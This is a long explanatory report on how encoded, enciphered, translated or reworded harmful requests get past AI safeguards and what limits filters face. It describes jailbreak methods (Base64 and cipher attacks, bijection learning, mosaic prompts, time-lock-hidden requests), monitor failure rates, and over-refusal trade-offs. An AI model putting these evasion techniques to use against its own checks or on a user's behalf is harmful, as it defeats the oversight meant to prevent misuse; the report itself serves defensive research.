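# Defending AI models against encoded, translated and unfamiliar forms of harmful requests

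## How AI models are safeguarded and how a change of form can defeat the safeguards

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous collection of writing to continue and answer text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A capable model can write text that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore give the model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and add separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what it learned to refuse.

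Many jailbreaks keep the request and change only its form. A model that refuses a question in plain English may answer it when it is encoded in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters), translated into a rarely written language, or turned into a poem. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early example in *Jailbroken*. The model Claude v1.3 refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question was in Base64. They called the underlying condition mismatched generalization, meaning that the model can understand a form of input that its safety training never covered.

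### What happens to a request

Most people use a website or programming interface to reach a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore inspect every request and answer. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home gets the trained refusals but none of the outer checks.

An input classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model, first scores how harmful the request looks. If the score passes a threshold set by the developer, the system returns a stock refusal and the main model never receives the request. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, this is the most common way to deploy a safeguard. The filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) also blocks requests with high scores, but for scores in a middle range it lets the main model answer, then checks the answer before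 releasing it.

The model may still refuse a request that gets through. The same network produces both the answers and the trained refusals, so engineers cannot inspect or replace refusal as a separate component. Refusal therefore depends on the network connecting the text with the kinds of request it learned to decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes two further checks, which cover the model's answers. In higher-risk uses, probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text) look for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When a probe fires, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier scan. A fast classifier flags anything that touches on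 biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, decides whether the response falls into a high-risk category. The slower model reviews only what the classifier flags, so if a change of form hides the topic from the classifier, the slower model may never review the response.

Checking the model's answer helps against disguised requests because often only the request is disguised. A question in Base64 may produce an answer in plain English, which an output classifier can read. However, attackers can also ask the model to disguise its answer. When Wei and colleagues tested encoded questions and encoded answers separately on models from 2023, encoding the question helped attacks more than encoding the answer, and encoding both worked best by far.

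The last safeguard applies to the account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then block requests more strictly, restrict access or ban the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Someone looking for a form that works will probably fail many times first, leaving a record that these account checks can use.

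Developers call this arrangement defense in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that no single layer is perfect, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. This depends on the layers failing on different requests, which figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allow a rough check of. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, the monitoring system caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the answer and 94.8% overall. If the overall figure counts a catch at either point, as its size suggests, the system would have missed about 1.3% of cases (12.3% of 10.3%) had the two checks failed independently. It actually missed 5.2%. For cybersecurity, the same calculation predicts about 5%, but the actual share was 19.4%, so the two checks tend to miss the same cases.

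Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar overlap between monitors and the model's own refusals. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent, from blunt to indirect. Gemma-4-31B, an openly downloadable model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in some softer wording. Of these, the best of four text classifiers let 153 through and the worst 321. Seven monitors together, held to the same rate of false alarms as one, let 184 through, more than the best classifier did alone. OpenAI trains its refusals and its classifiers separately to make their errors less alike. This is a sensible precaution, but Karne's result suggests that separately built systems can still share a weakness.

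### One sentence in four forms

The table gives a harmless question in plain English and in three disguises.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Where is the library? |
| Base64 | V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIGxpYnJhcnk/ |
| ROT13 | Jurer vf gur yvoenel? |
| Letter substitution | Vitkt ol zit sowkqkn? |

Base64 writes every three bytes (three characters in English text) as four characters from a set of 64, so "Whe" becomes "V2hl". ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and doing it twice restores the original. The substitution in the last row replaces the alphabet, in order, with the letters of a keyboard, starting with Q, W, E.

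Suppose a word filter searches text for a list of strings that includes "library". It finds the word only in the first row. Adding the Base64 version of the word to the list would not fix this, because Base64 encodes characters in groups of three, and the result depends on where in a group the word starts. On its own, "library" becomes "bGlicmFyeQ==", but in the sentence it starts partway through a group and becomes part of "IGxpYnJhcnk/". The filter has to decode the text before searching it.

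A small classifier trained on labelled examples can judge the forms those examples contained. It may well detect that the Base64 line is not ordinary prose, but that is a weak reason to block it, since programmers often paste Base64 into chat windows for routine purposes. ROT13 and the substitution preserve the spaces, word lengths and question mark, which reveal very little about the meaning.

Base64 and ROT13 appear many times in a large model's training data. Wei and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could already follow instructions in Base64 without a separate decoding step. A model can easily read the substitution if it has the table of letters, but otherwise it has to work out the rule from seventeen letters, which may not be enough.

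### Four ways of changing form

Public encodings, such as Base64, ROT13 and Morse code, follow fixed, published rules, so a defender can run a decoder in front of the classifier. Covering every case is difficult, however, because there are many encodings and an attacker can apply one on top of another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the research organization FAR.AI, classes encodings as "transformations" and gives two reasons why they might work. The model may have had less safety training on the form, or the outer checks may fail to read it.

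A user may invent a cipher for only one conversation. The letters of the alphabet can be substituted for one another in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, so no defender can keep a decoder ready for each. But unless the model can work out the cipher unaided, the user has to explain it, and a classifier can learn to detect such explanations.

Translating a harmful request can get it past a model's safeguards when the main model handles the language better than the safeguards do, even though anyone who reads the language can still understand the request. This is most likely with low-resource languages, which have little text in the model's training data.

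When a harmful request is written in an ordinary genre or file format, such as a poem, a story, code or a table of data, its words remain readable, so a word filter may still catch them. But the text as a whole looks less like the requests that the safeguards learned from. Karne's indirect questions are a similar case, because they are normal English with no encoding to undo.

The categories overlap. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, mention misspelling and coded language as ways past a filter, and either could count as a crude cipher or as slang. Distinguishing the categories is useful mainly because they need different remedies, since a decoder that handles Base64 doesn't help with a request written in verse.

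### How researchers measure attacks

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer. The rate depends on what counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and a third class for unclear cases, such as when a model misread the disguised text. They did not grade the answers for accuracy. With ciphers in particular, a low success rate can mean that the safeguards worked or that the model could not understand the request.

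The number of attempts also matters. Karne drew eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if any response complied. In some of its tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of several attacks. If an attack works 2% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but the exact threshold varies between studies. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. In outside testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI first screened for methods that produced forbidden output on "multiple examples", before longer tests. The two studies' counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore not comparable.

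A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack draws on knowledge of the defense or of its responses. Timm and colleagues call adaptive attacks "dynamic." They still count an attack as static if another AI model has rewritten it, as long as that model is not given the target's responses.

A model's score on a fixed set of attacks depends as much on which models the attacks were written for as on the model being tested. OpenAI assembled a set of attacks that had been aimed at earlier models and ran them without the outer safeguards. In the high-risk biology group, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the low score is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat the older models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data. This comes close to testing on a held-out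 attack family, a type of attack that developers keep out of a defense's training and use only to test it.

### Missed attacks and blocked harmless requests

A system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Every attack success rate therefore needs to appear with a figure for over-refusal, which is when a safeguard blocks harmless requests.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a strict threshold, its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995. At a looser threshold, it catches 80 and wrongly blocks 1%, or 999. The strict threshold catches 15 more harmful requests but blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, about 266 for each additional harmful request caught.

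If 10 of the harmful requests arrive in a form that the classifier cannot read, so that it scores them like ordinary text, it will block them at the same rate as ordinary text. Even the cautious setting would stop only one every two days, on average. Tightening the threshold helps against attacks that look somewhat suspicious to the classifier, but provides almost no protection against those it scores like ordinary text. Karne saw a milder version of this in real classifiers. Even at thresholds that flagged 10% of harmless prompts, the text classifiers on average still passed more than a third of the 344 reworded requests.

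Safeguards that block more harmful requests can also block more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's safeguarded models with biology questions. OpenAI reports that refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% with GPT-6 Astra, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The share of harmful requests that got through roughly halved and the share of harmless requests blocked rose almost fivefold, though the model changed as well as its safeguards. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, one configuration of the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but also blocked 24 harmless prompts chosen to sound alarming. The model behind the filter refused only three more of the harmless prompts.

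Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and rerouted them to a weaker model. By August, a retrained classifier had cut those reroutings by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

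### The problem of attacks nobody has written

All of these measurements require attacks that somebody has written, or that a program somebody wrote has generated. Timm and colleagues started from 67 techniques, either published or their own, and found more than 10⁸ permitted combinations. That was far too many to run, so they tested a sample. The count includes only combinations of techniques already on their list.

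OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after fixes. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with unusually detailed access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those as well, and the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The 0% result applies to only one attack, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about others, including forms of request that nobody has yet tried. It is unclear what tests of known attacks can show about these.

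## Theory of why safeguards built from known examples leave gaps

Whether a safeguard catches an unfamiliar form of request depends on how far it generalizes beyond its training examples. A 2023 hypothesis explains why a model's refusals may generalize less than its other abilities. Several mathematical proofs show that certain kinds of filter cannot catch every harmful request, however well developers train them.

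### Two stages of training with different coverage

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, covers many languages, computer code and encoded data. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and most of them look like ordinary requests. Wei and colleagues argued that this difference produces mismatched generalization. For example, the model learns to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contains no harmful requests encoded that way.

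"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" distinguishes gaps in what safety training covers from a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to refuse against its training to follow instructions. In role play, a common example, the request may be in plain English that safety training covered well, but the model has also learned to follow instructions to play a character.

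Wei and colleagues could confirm the hypothesis only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data. They used the hypothesis to design new attacks, many of which worked. This is decent evidence, but a model that had seen a few encoded requests in safety training and learned too little from them would behave much the same way.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone will not make refusals carry over to more forms of harmful request, because nothing in the training process makes refusals spread as widely as abilities do. GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected from attacks in Base64 because it could not follow instructions in that encoding, but the more capable GPT-4 could follow them and so lacked that protection. Safety training has to cover each new form that a model learns to read. Combinations add many more, since ten encodings give 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered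 triples. The argument is only about scale, so it leaves open whether larger models with much broader safety training would close the gap.

Wei and colleagues concluded that defenses need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers have the same difficulty. Parity is probably not enough, however, because a filter as capable as the main model may decode a harmful request and still fail to flag it if its developers train it on the same narrow set of examples.

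### Counting the ciphers

Letter-substitution ciphers show how much a training set can leave out. A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on, so there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible substitution tables. Some swap only two letters and leave most words readable, but about 37% of the tables, or 1.5 × 10²⁶, replace every letter. A training set with a trillion enciphered requests, each using a different table, would cover about one table in 400 trillion.

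A defense that works from a list cannot cover all 26! substitution ciphers, but that does not rule out a defense that judges meaning. Classifiers routinely judge sentences that nobody has written before, even though a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of twenty words, far more than there are substitution ciphers. If a safeguard could first undo the cipher and then judge the result, one procedure would cover all of these ciphers.

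Undoing a substitution cipher is feasible. Picking one table out of 26! possible tables takes about 88 bits of information, and English is so repetitive that around thirty letters of enciphered text usually contain enough to identify the table. The number of possible tables therefore matters less than whether the filter has the ability and computing time to decode a request. The filter must also be ready to do this for every request, including the harmless ones.

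### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a perfect judge of meaning could exist. They defined a filter by the set of texts it permits, P. The filter passes any text in P unchanged and replaces any other text with one from P, such as a refusal.

The first argument applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, to prompts that contain programs, such as instructions for unscrambling the rest of the prompt. Let ℙ be a set of permitted behaviors that includes some possible behaviors of programs but not all. Let ⟨M⟩ be the text of a program M, and let L(M), the set of inputs it accepts, represent its behavior. The theorem implies that the set {⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ ℙ} is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden.

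The usual proof starts with an arbitrary program A and a second program that runs A and, if A ever finishes, does something forbidden. A perfect filter would block the second program exactly when A finishes, so it could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept prompts of limited length. A real filter can also refuse any program it cannot analyze, though it will then refuse some harmless ones.

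Their second argument does hold for texts of limited length. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and let P be the set of permitted texts. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user describes, and so return g(x) in place of x. They also required a forbidden text to stay forbidden in any disguise the user can undo: if x ∉ P, then g(x) ∉ P. By their theorem, if a filter sees only the model's answer and does not know which transformations the user knows, then P ∈ {∅, Σⁿ}, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

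To prove this, suppose that a filter permits "The library opens at nine" and forbids "The party is on Friday" because it would spoil a surprise. Some reversible transformation swaps these two sentences. If the user knows the transformation, the model can answer with the library sentence and the user will understand the party sentence. The filter must therefore forbid the library sentence too, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence it permits.

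This standard is very demanding because it forbids any text that might carry a forbidden meaning to someone, even a library's opening hours. The example also depends on a user who can write down the swap and so already knows the secret. Glukhov and colleagues noted that a real attacker would need a transformation that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, such as ordinary encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could refuse. The theorem shows that a filter that checks only answers can never guarantee that they are safe, but such a filter might still catch most of the disguises people actually use.

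The same paper describes "mosaic prompts", which get around even a filter that judges each text correctly. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. In the extreme case, where a filter permits only two different answers, a user could still learn one binary digit per conversation. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. In more realistic cases the user must already know how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger. Glukhov and colleagues recommended borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security, and monitoring could notice 8,000 strange conversations from one account.

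### Requests locked inside a puzzle

Filters have less computing power than the models they guard. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that this makes filters cheap and easy to add but also gives attackers a weakness to exploit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this difference in power.

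Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until later. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so cryptographers believe that adding more computers does not help. The maker has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, the maker computes e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n, which gives the same solution.

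If n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, gets a remainder of 24, and finds that the remainder when 2²⁴ is divided by 55 is 16. With numbers this small, the shortcut saves little work. When n has 600 digits, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs billions.

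The theorem starts from an ordinary model M and a program G that writes varied, innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues required the filter to let G's prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything. They then proved that there exist an adversarial prompt writer G′ and a modified model M′ with these properties:

- When G′ hides a harmful request m in a prompt, M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to m itself.
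- On innocent prompts from G, M′ nearly always behaves like M.
- Any filter that runs in time o(t^ε), for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can barely tell the prompts of G′ from those of G. In plain terms, the filter is much too slow to solve the puzzle.

In the proof, G′ encrypts the request, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits, which a filter might flag, so G′ hides them in normal prose. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. If "red" and "blue" are equally likely, one binary digit decides between them, and anyone with the same language model can work back from the word to the digit. G′ uses the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random ones, and the result reads like any other text from G. M′ recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the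 request and answers it. A filter without time for the squarings needed to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The formal version covers a narrower case than this sketch. The hidden message is very short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter (the number that sets the size of the primes), and M′ checks its result against a stored list of the harmful messages.

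M′ is also an odd model, built to look for puzzles hidden in its prompts. Ball and colleagues conceded that it is contrived, since the theorem proves only that such models exist. In defense, they cited the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. The theft is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that commercial models resemble M′. A later study inspired by the theorem is more relevant to real products. According to Quanta Magazine, its researchers used a simple substitution cipher to get requests past the filters of several commercial models.

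Ball and colleagues also proved versions of this result for stronger filters. If M′ and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can detect the hidden request, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Another version uses a public key that the filter can also see, while only M′ holds the matching private key. Both versions require a model set up to help the attacker, for example by planting the key during training, and an ordinary user who writes jailbreaks doesn't have such a model.

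A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues showed that a hidden request can survive this if text can carry a watermark (a concealed statistical signal) that withstands the same edits. They noted that nobody can yet build watermarks that are fully proven to do so.

In their theorem on output filters, Ball and colleagues showed that for every model M, there exist a model M′ and a measure of harm such that the answers of M′ are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the answers of M. This holds even if the filter also sees the prompt and runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm represents real-world effects, which neither the model nor the filter can observe. They gave the example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They said that output filters are trivial to build where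 harm is easy to recognize. The theorem is therefore less relevant to a step-by-step recipe for a weapon than to advice whose effects appear only later.

### A claim about all guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considered the assumptions of Glukhov and colleagues too strong and tried to prove a limit that would hold for any system that computes. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics, and concludes that for every proof checker there is a true statement for which the checker accepts no proof.

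The statement in the proof is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Suppose the checker could verify this for some x. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until the checker accepted one for some x, and output that x. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n the program is shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

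NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as proof that some prompt will always defeat any finite set of guardrails. The proof does not seem to support that conclusion. Its unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that print x, not whether x is harmful. A filter can also block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through. NIST's practical advice, which is sound with or without the theorem, is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack gets through, until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

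### Which safeguards the proofs cover

The table shows whether each of the main theorems rules out a guarantee for three stronger kinds of safeguard.

| Theorem | Filter as strong as the model | Probe reading the model's activations | Check that sees request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, answers only | Yes, if it sees only the answer | No | No |
| Ball and colleagues, time-lock puzzle | No | No | No |
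| Ball and colleagues, secret or public key | Yes, if the model holds a key | No | No |
| Ball and colleagues, output filter | Yes | No | Yes, where harm is hard to judge |

A filter with as much computing time as M′ could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues replied that a developer with such a filter might as well use it in place of the model, and would then have to work out how to make it safe. But a filter only has to classify requests, which is much simpler than carrying them out, so a developer could reasonably train a second copy of the model just to classify. The obstacle is cost, and a cheaper two-tier scan like OpenAI's still depends on the weaker classifier in its first tier.

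All of these proofs treat the model as a closed box. M′ has to recover the hidden request before it can answer, so the request exists in readable form somewhere in its internal computation, where a probe might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues said they had not considered methods like this, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such methods. Their doubt is reasonable because developers train probes on examples too, so a probe may miss patterns that those examples did not contain.

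Checking the answer would stop the simplest use of the time-lock construction, because M′ responds to the hidden request as openly as M would. The attacker could also ask for a disguised answer, and a filter that saw only the answer would then have the problem Glukhov and colleagues described. Their strict theorem doesn't cover an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Such a classifier can undo the disguise if the request explains it openly, but seeing the request helps much less when the request is hidden too. Neither paper proves that a system combining all these safeguards around an ordinary model must fail.

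### The cryptography behind the proofs

The theorems of Glukhov and colleagues need no cryptographic assumption. Ball and colleagues' time-lock theorem assumes that nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the factors of n. Anyone who could factor n quickly could use the maker's shortcut, and a large enough quantum computer could factor it quickly. The secret-key version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of cryptography depends on. The public-key version needs only that some secure form of public-key encryption exists.

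Time-lock puzzles require more specific assumptions than much of cryptography does. Ananth and Lin (2026) note in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* that nobody can build one from an idealized random function alone. They get around this by making the puzzle a quantum state, which a user can't enter into a chatbot as text.

In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on lattice cryptography, a leading candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, its running time is n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026)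 concludes that two central problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the extra structure in these lattices makes encryption more efficient, and that the attack has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use.

Ball and colleagues' proof uses factoring instead of lattices, so this attack does not affect it. They mention that others have built time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem, but leave open whether their theorem extends to those. CIRG reports no better attack on unstructured lattices, which ordinary LWE uses, and regards some of Anthropic's other findings as evidence that these lattices are secure. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and draw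 on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, so a polynomial-time filter could not use them to break the encryption.

Goldwasser (2026) reports in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in some systems now in use, and that US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, does not think the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. The details remain private, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect factoring. Fast factoring would undo the time-lock proof, but real filters would gain little from it, since some already miss a substitution cipher that needs no hard mathematics.

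### Worst cases and success rates

The theorems imply that no developer can guarantee that a filter much weaker than the model, reading only the text of prompts, would catch every harmful request to every model that could be built. They do not show how often such a filter would fail. They hold whether it misses half of all disguised requests or one in a billion, and they give no estimate of how long a person would need to find a request that gets through.

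Cryptographers face the same gap between theory and practice. The new lattice attack overturned a belief about how fast security grows with size, yet CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG can estimate this because the attack is a definite procedure with steps that can be counted. Nobody can calculate the effort needed to find a new jailbreak in a comparable way, so those estimates have to come from experiments on actual models.

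## Experiments with encodings and ciphers

Since 2023, researchers have sent models the same harmful requests in plain English and in encoded form, and compared the responses. To interpret the results, they have had to work out whether a model that gave no harmful answer had refused the request or failed to decode it, and whether the harmful answers that models did give were any good.

### Base64 in 2023

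Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo with 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming. They labelled every response by hand because many were encoded and contained errors.

The table shows how many of the 32 requests each model answered, depending on which part of the exchange was in Base64.

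| Part in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Request only | 3 (9%) | 0 |
| Answer only | 2 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Request and answer | 11 (34%) | 12 (38%) |

The evidence that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer is weak, since the difference is a single request on GPT-4 and is reversed on Claude. The effect of encoding both is much clearer, and Wei and colleagues suggested a reason. Each piece of a model's answer depends on what the model has already written, so opening words in English can steer it back towards a refusal, and encoding the answer removes that cue.

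With only 32 requests, even the 34% is imprecise. The true rate for similar requests could plausibly lie anywhere between 20% and 52%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one request in Base64, refused two and gave unclear responses to the other 29. One role-play attack in plain English worked on 97% of the requests, so the low success rate of Base64 had little to do with good safety training.

The most successful attacks combined Base64 with instructions that made refusing awkward. Three such combinations succeeded on 56% to 94% of 32 requests with GPT-4 and on 66% to 84% with Claude. To check that they had not just tuned the attacks to those requests, Wei and colleagues ran the best ones on 317 more, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. GPT-4 had written these requests, and both models refused them in plain form. The strongest combination still succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and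 87% with Claude. Wei and colleagues did not test these combinations without Base64, so it is unclear how much the encoding contributed.

Training a model against one type of attack may do little to protect it against another. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every request in a role-play attack that worked on GPT-4 for 86% of the larger set of requests. But it was as vulnerable to Base64 attacks as GPT-4 was.

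### From published codes to invented ciphers

An invented cipher helps an attacker only if the model can learn it during the conversation, and the first experiments suggested that models could not.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of harmful request, in English and Chinese. Their method, CipherChat, gives the model an explanation of a cipher and a few enciphered examples, then continues the conversation in cipher. With the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, human judges found that 94% of GPT-4's replies made sense, but none of GPT-3.5's did. The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge which answers were unsafe. For English requests about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 55% in Morse code, 73% in the Caesar cipher and 68% in ASCII (the numbers that computers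 use for characters), compared with none in plain English.

These figures overstate the effect of the ciphers, because the examples in the prompt were themselves harmful conversations. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 68% to 2% for ASCII and from 73% to 26% for the Caesar cipher. The harmful examples alone were not enough either, since in plain English they produced unsafe answers only 1% of the time. Yet when the prompt told GPT-4 it was using a cipher but kept all the text in plain English, the rate reached 71%. That result looks more like role play than mismatched generalization, because the safety training had covered ordinary English well.

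Ciphers with a random alphabet did not work at all, even with more than ten examples. Yuan and colleagues inferred that models could use only the letter ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data.

That conclusion held for about a year, until *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) showed that models could learn new ciphers within a single conversation. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, such as a letter-substitution table. A program can generate a new random table for every attempt, so an attacker whose table fails can try another. An automatic judge screened the responses, and people then removed those that were not specific, accurate and harmful enough.

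The table compares this method with 11 fixed encodings from earlier studies, using 320 harmful requests. A request counts as answered if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Random ciphers | Attempts allowed | Any of 11 fixed encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 20 | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 20 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 20 | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 40 | 28% |

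The comparison favors the random ciphers, because they had up to 40 attempts and the fixed encodings had only 11. Huang and colleagues report that repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate on every model, so a single attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have succeeded less than 43% of the time. But having many attempts is also the real advantage of this type of attack, since an attacker can keep generating new random tables after trying all 11 fixed encodings.

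Invented ciphers have been less successful against newer models. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024), Handa, Zhang and colleagues tested known and invented ciphers with 50 harmful requests. They added GPT-5, released in August 2025, in a later revision. On GPT-4o, the best single cipher succeeded on 40% of the requests, and the best combination of two, one applied on top of the other, succeeded on 78%. On GPT-5, none of the eight single ciphers succeeded on any request, and the best layered variant succeeded on 8%.

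Handa and colleagues present the rise from 0% with single ciphers to 8% with layered ones as evidence that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to complex attacks. The 8% is four of 50 requests, from the most successful of twelve layered variants. Across all twelve, the judge marked 14 of 600 responses (2.3%) as unsafe, compared with none of 400 for single ciphers. Layering probably helps attacks slightly, but the larger change is the fall from 78% on GPT-4o to 8% on a model that reasons better. Success rates for encodings were also low in the MLCommons benchmark, a later industry test.

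The same study gives a much higher rate, 72%, for gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released for download. That figure is doubtful because the model's written reasoning often mentions harmful content before its answer, and the automatic judge often counted this as an unsafe response.

### The capability threshold

A disguised request succeeds only if the model understands it and then does not refuse. If the model understands a share d of the requests and refuses a share r of those it understands, the attack success rate is

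d × (1 − r).

Suppose one model understands 5% of enciphered requests and refuses none of those, while another understands 95% and refuses 95% of those. The attack succeeds about 5% of the time against both. If the next version of each model understands every cipher and refuses at the same rate, the first will answer every request and the second will still answer only 5%. The first model seemed safe only because it couldn't understand most of the requests.

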